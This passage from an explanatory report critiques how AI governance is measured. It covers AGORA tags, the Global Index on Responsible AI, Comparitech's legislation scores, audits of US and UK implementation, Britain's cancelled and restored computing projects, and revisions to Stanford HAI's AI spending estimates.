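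Adding up the scores is also a choice, and it rewards volume. Under equal weights, Westland could overtake Eastland by issuing three more guidelines. Averaging across a country's measures avoids this, but Eastland's score would then fall from 0.80 to 0.43 if it kept its law and added one modest guideline. A careful researcher would publish the separate feature scores and check whether the order holds under other reasonable weights. If it does not, the researcher would report that the two countries cannot be ranked.

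### Tags and coverage scores in AGORA

AGORA, the archive at Georgetown University, labels documents but does not score their strength. Its annotators tag each one by the risks and harms it addresses, the means of governance it uses, its incentives to comply and the uses of AI it covers. Software drafts some of the summaries and tags, and the archive flags records with unreviewed machine output.

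Researchers at MIT scored the AGORA documents in their AI Governance Map from 1 to 3 on how extensively each covers 24 kinds of risk and 14 sectors of the economy. To be rated as good coverage, a document must refer to the subject clearly and specifically and describe it in several sentences. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses these scores to look for gaps in American federal policy.

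The scores can help identify subjects that lawmakers have neglected, but they measure how much attention a subject gets, not how strong the rules on it are. A ten-page voluntary guide to fair hiring would score higher on discrimination than a one-sentence ban with a heavy fine. A sector can also look neglected when older laws already protect people in it, because AGORA usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI.

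### Frameworks and action in the Global Index

The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, comes closer to measuring delivery. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (2024) lists "AI governance does not translate into responsible AI" as its first finding. The second edition, from July 2026, covers 135 countries and records whether a framework exists, such as a law, strategy or guideline, separately from evidence that the government has acted on it. One local expert in each country collected the evidence, which covers November 2023 to September 2025.

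The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average score of about 35 out of 100, with Norway first at 74.7. The experts found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had an active framework on a topic, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. In the Global South, 78% of frameworks on responsible AI are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

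Delivery varied greatly by subject. In Africa, the experts found evidence of action on about 66% of frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Governments may care more about skills, but training is also easier to detect because it leaves evidence such as a budget and a list of graduates. An agency may take an ethical principle seriously without leaving any evidence. Worldwide, 58% of countries have some framework on transparency in AI, but only 18% require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

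The implementation test is fairly easy to pass because evidence can be an institution, a programme, a budget or a consultation. A government can pass by budgeting money it never spends, so the 55% figure does not mean that governments kept 55% of their promises. The figure could also be too low, since a local expert can find only what is public or what officials will share. With one expert per country, part of the difference between two countries may come from how hard each expert looked. British and Canadian public bodies helped fund the index, which ranks both countries.

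The scores are also a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates AI. Japan, whose AI act has no penalties, scores 55.7, while South Korea scores 47.7. South Korea's act took effect almost four months after the data end, and the index covers much more than the regulation of companies, including workers' rights, inclusion and AI in public services.

### Comparitech's points

*AI legislation*, by Comparitech, a consumer website that reviews security software, scores the AI laws of 178 countries out of 14. A country gets two points for an enacted AI law or one for a proposed law, and one more for any supplementary law. The other points are for provisions such as protection against deepfakes, a regulator or fines. Denmark, France and Greece lead with 13, and the other EU countries have 12. Kazakhstan has 11, South Korea and Vietnam have 10, and the United States has 4.

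This method is easy to follow but crude, because most features earn a point just for being present. South Korea and the EU each get one point for fines, although South Korea's maximum is about $20,000 and the EU's is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Denmark's extra point is for a change to copyright law that parliament had not yet passed.

Comparitech also applies its scoring rules unevenly. France gets an extra point for criminalising some deepfakes, but Italy does not, although its 2025 law also made harmful deepfakes a crime. The points listed for the EU's AI Act add up to 11, not 12, apparently because the list gives one point for indirect protection of workers where the scoring rule gives two for direct protection. Some of the rules that earn EU countries points, including most of those on hiring software, will not apply until December 2027.

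The scores can be set beside the number of AI laws in Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

| Country | AI laws, 2016–25 | Comparitech (out of 14) | Global Index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 4 | 53 |
| South Korea | 17 | 10 | 48 |
| France | 10 | 13 | 70 |
| Italy | 9 | 12 | 73 |

How well American policy scores depends on the ranking. The United States has the most laws of the four countries but by far the lowest score from Comparitech, which leaves out state laws such as California's. In the Global Index, it is slightly ahead of South Korea. France and Italy do well on both scores despite passing fewer laws, largely because both scores give them credit for the AI Act, which Stanford's totals leave out.

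### Did governments carry out their plans?

The most direct test of delivery is to list every promise in a document and look for proof that the government kept it. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho did this for two US executive orders and a statute in *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). Using public sources, they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements as met. One order told agencies to publish plans describing their powers to regulate AI, and 88% of the agencies examined had not done so. Some may have done the work without publishing it, but the instructions were binding, so legal force alone did not ensure that agencies carried them out.

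Auditors have better access than outside scholars. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Fifteen of the 20 lists had gaps or errors. An agency could therefore pass a check of whether it had a list without giving the public a reliable one.

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023, two years after the government promised in its National AI Strategy that the public sector would set an example in using AI safely. It found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes, and 21% had their own AI strategy. These figures measure adoption, which is only part of what the government promised, and they date from when most bodies had only begun to try generative AI.

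The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's AI plans in May 2024 and found that the European Commission had increased its spending on AI research but had not attracted much more private money. It also found that the EU's investment targets had not changed since 2018. Vague or outdated targets make delivery hard to judge because almost any result can count as progress.

Surveys of officials can also reveal when an ambitious plan never reached the people who were supposed to follow it. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) uses answers from 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Britain, India and Saudi Arabia, about how they use AI at work and how far their employers enable them to. The index does not show whether a regulator enforces rules on private companies.

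### Britain's cancelled computers

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that its Conservative predecessor had announced. About £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a group of computers that researchers share. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

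In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the new government promised to increase the research resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030. In June 2025 it announced about £1 billion for that expansion and up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

These announcements add up to about £3.05 billion, but that total counts the same machine in Edinburgh twice. Without the cancelled projects, the total is £1.75 billion, which is planned rather than spent. Someone who checked only in late 2024 would have concluded that Britain had abandoned its plans, while a check in mid-2025 alone might have missed that researchers had lost most of a year. To measure delivery, a tracker has to record when the government pays for each project and when it opens.

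### Counting the money

Estimates of the same AI spending differ greatly, even for money already committed, which should be firmer evidence than announcements. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2025 put US federal AI contracts at $5.2 billion for 2013 to 2023. The 2026 edition gives $3.9 billion for 2013 to 2024. Because the lower total includes an extra year, the difference over the same years is larger than $1.3 billion.

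| Spending on AI, 2013–23 (US$ billion) | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US contracts | 5.23 | 3.22 | −38% |
| US grants | 19.75 | 10.83 | −45% |
| British contracts | 0.57 | 1.14 | +100% |
| German contracts | 0.28 | 0.30 | +7% |

The American total fell mainly because the researchers changed how they count long-running awards. They used to count an entire award from its first day if any payment on it mentioned AI, so that money an agency committed and later took back would not distort the total. But agencies have increasingly added AI work to awards they made years ago, so this rule counted years of unrelated spending as AI spending. The researchers now count only payments after AI first appears in an award, as Stanford HAI explains in the appendix to the 2026 edition.

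For example, an agency might pay $5 million a year from 2016 to 2023 for a contract to maintain its computers, with $1 million of that going each year from 2021 to an AI tool that looks for fraud. Under the old rule, the full $40 million would count. Under the new one, only the $15 million paid from 2021 on would count, which is much closer to the $3 million spent on AI but still five times as much.

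The estimate for contracts fell by 23% for 2023 alone and by 41% for the ten years before it, which is consistent with the old rule having mostly inflated earlier spending. The researchers also changed their source of contract data, so the new rule may not account for the whole fall. Grants are a better test of the new rule because their data come from the same federal website in both editions, and the estimate for grants fell even more than the estimate for contracts.

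The 2026 edition also separately lists a third kind of award, "other transaction agreements", which are flexible deals outside the usual purchasing rules. Adding them to the contracts gives about $3.8 billion up to 2023, still well below the old figure.

The doubling of the British figure is harder to explain. Most of the increase seems to come from 2021, when British commitments were about $0.6 billion in the new data, more than the old total for all eleven years. Stanford HAI warns that British and EU records often give the maximum value of a long-term purchasing agreement instead of what the government paid, so one or two large agreements could explain the increase. Together, the revisions reduce the ratio of American to British contract value from about 9:1 to less than 3:1. If a strength index used these contracts to score budgets, the gap between the two countries would shrink even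 though neither government had changed its spending.

Stanford HAI advised against using the 2025 figures to compare countries directly, mainly because it had grant data only for the United States. More than a quarter of the matched contracts also had no dollar value, and the British data left out Northern Ireland. American records are incomplete too, since 49 federal bodies did not report to the government's spending website in the 2022 fiscal year.

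Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, searched US federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found less than $1 billion committed under contracts up to September 2023, less than a third of Stanford HAI's revised figure for roughly the same period. Their search would miss descriptions that mention only "machine learning", which probably explains part of the gap.

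Denford and colleagues find that the government has committed $7.2 billion through contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, and could spend $91.8 billion if it used every contract to the full. The Defense Department accounts for almost 99% of the larger total. A politician could truthfully quote either total, but only the smaller one is good evidence of delivery.

Denford and colleagues conclude that the growth in contracts strongly supports the aim of faster innovation in America's AI Action Plan. But the period they studied begins 22 months before the White House published the plan, so part of the spending cannot have resulted from it. To attribute growth to the plan, a researcher would have to separate the contracts agencies signed because of it from those they would have signed anyway.
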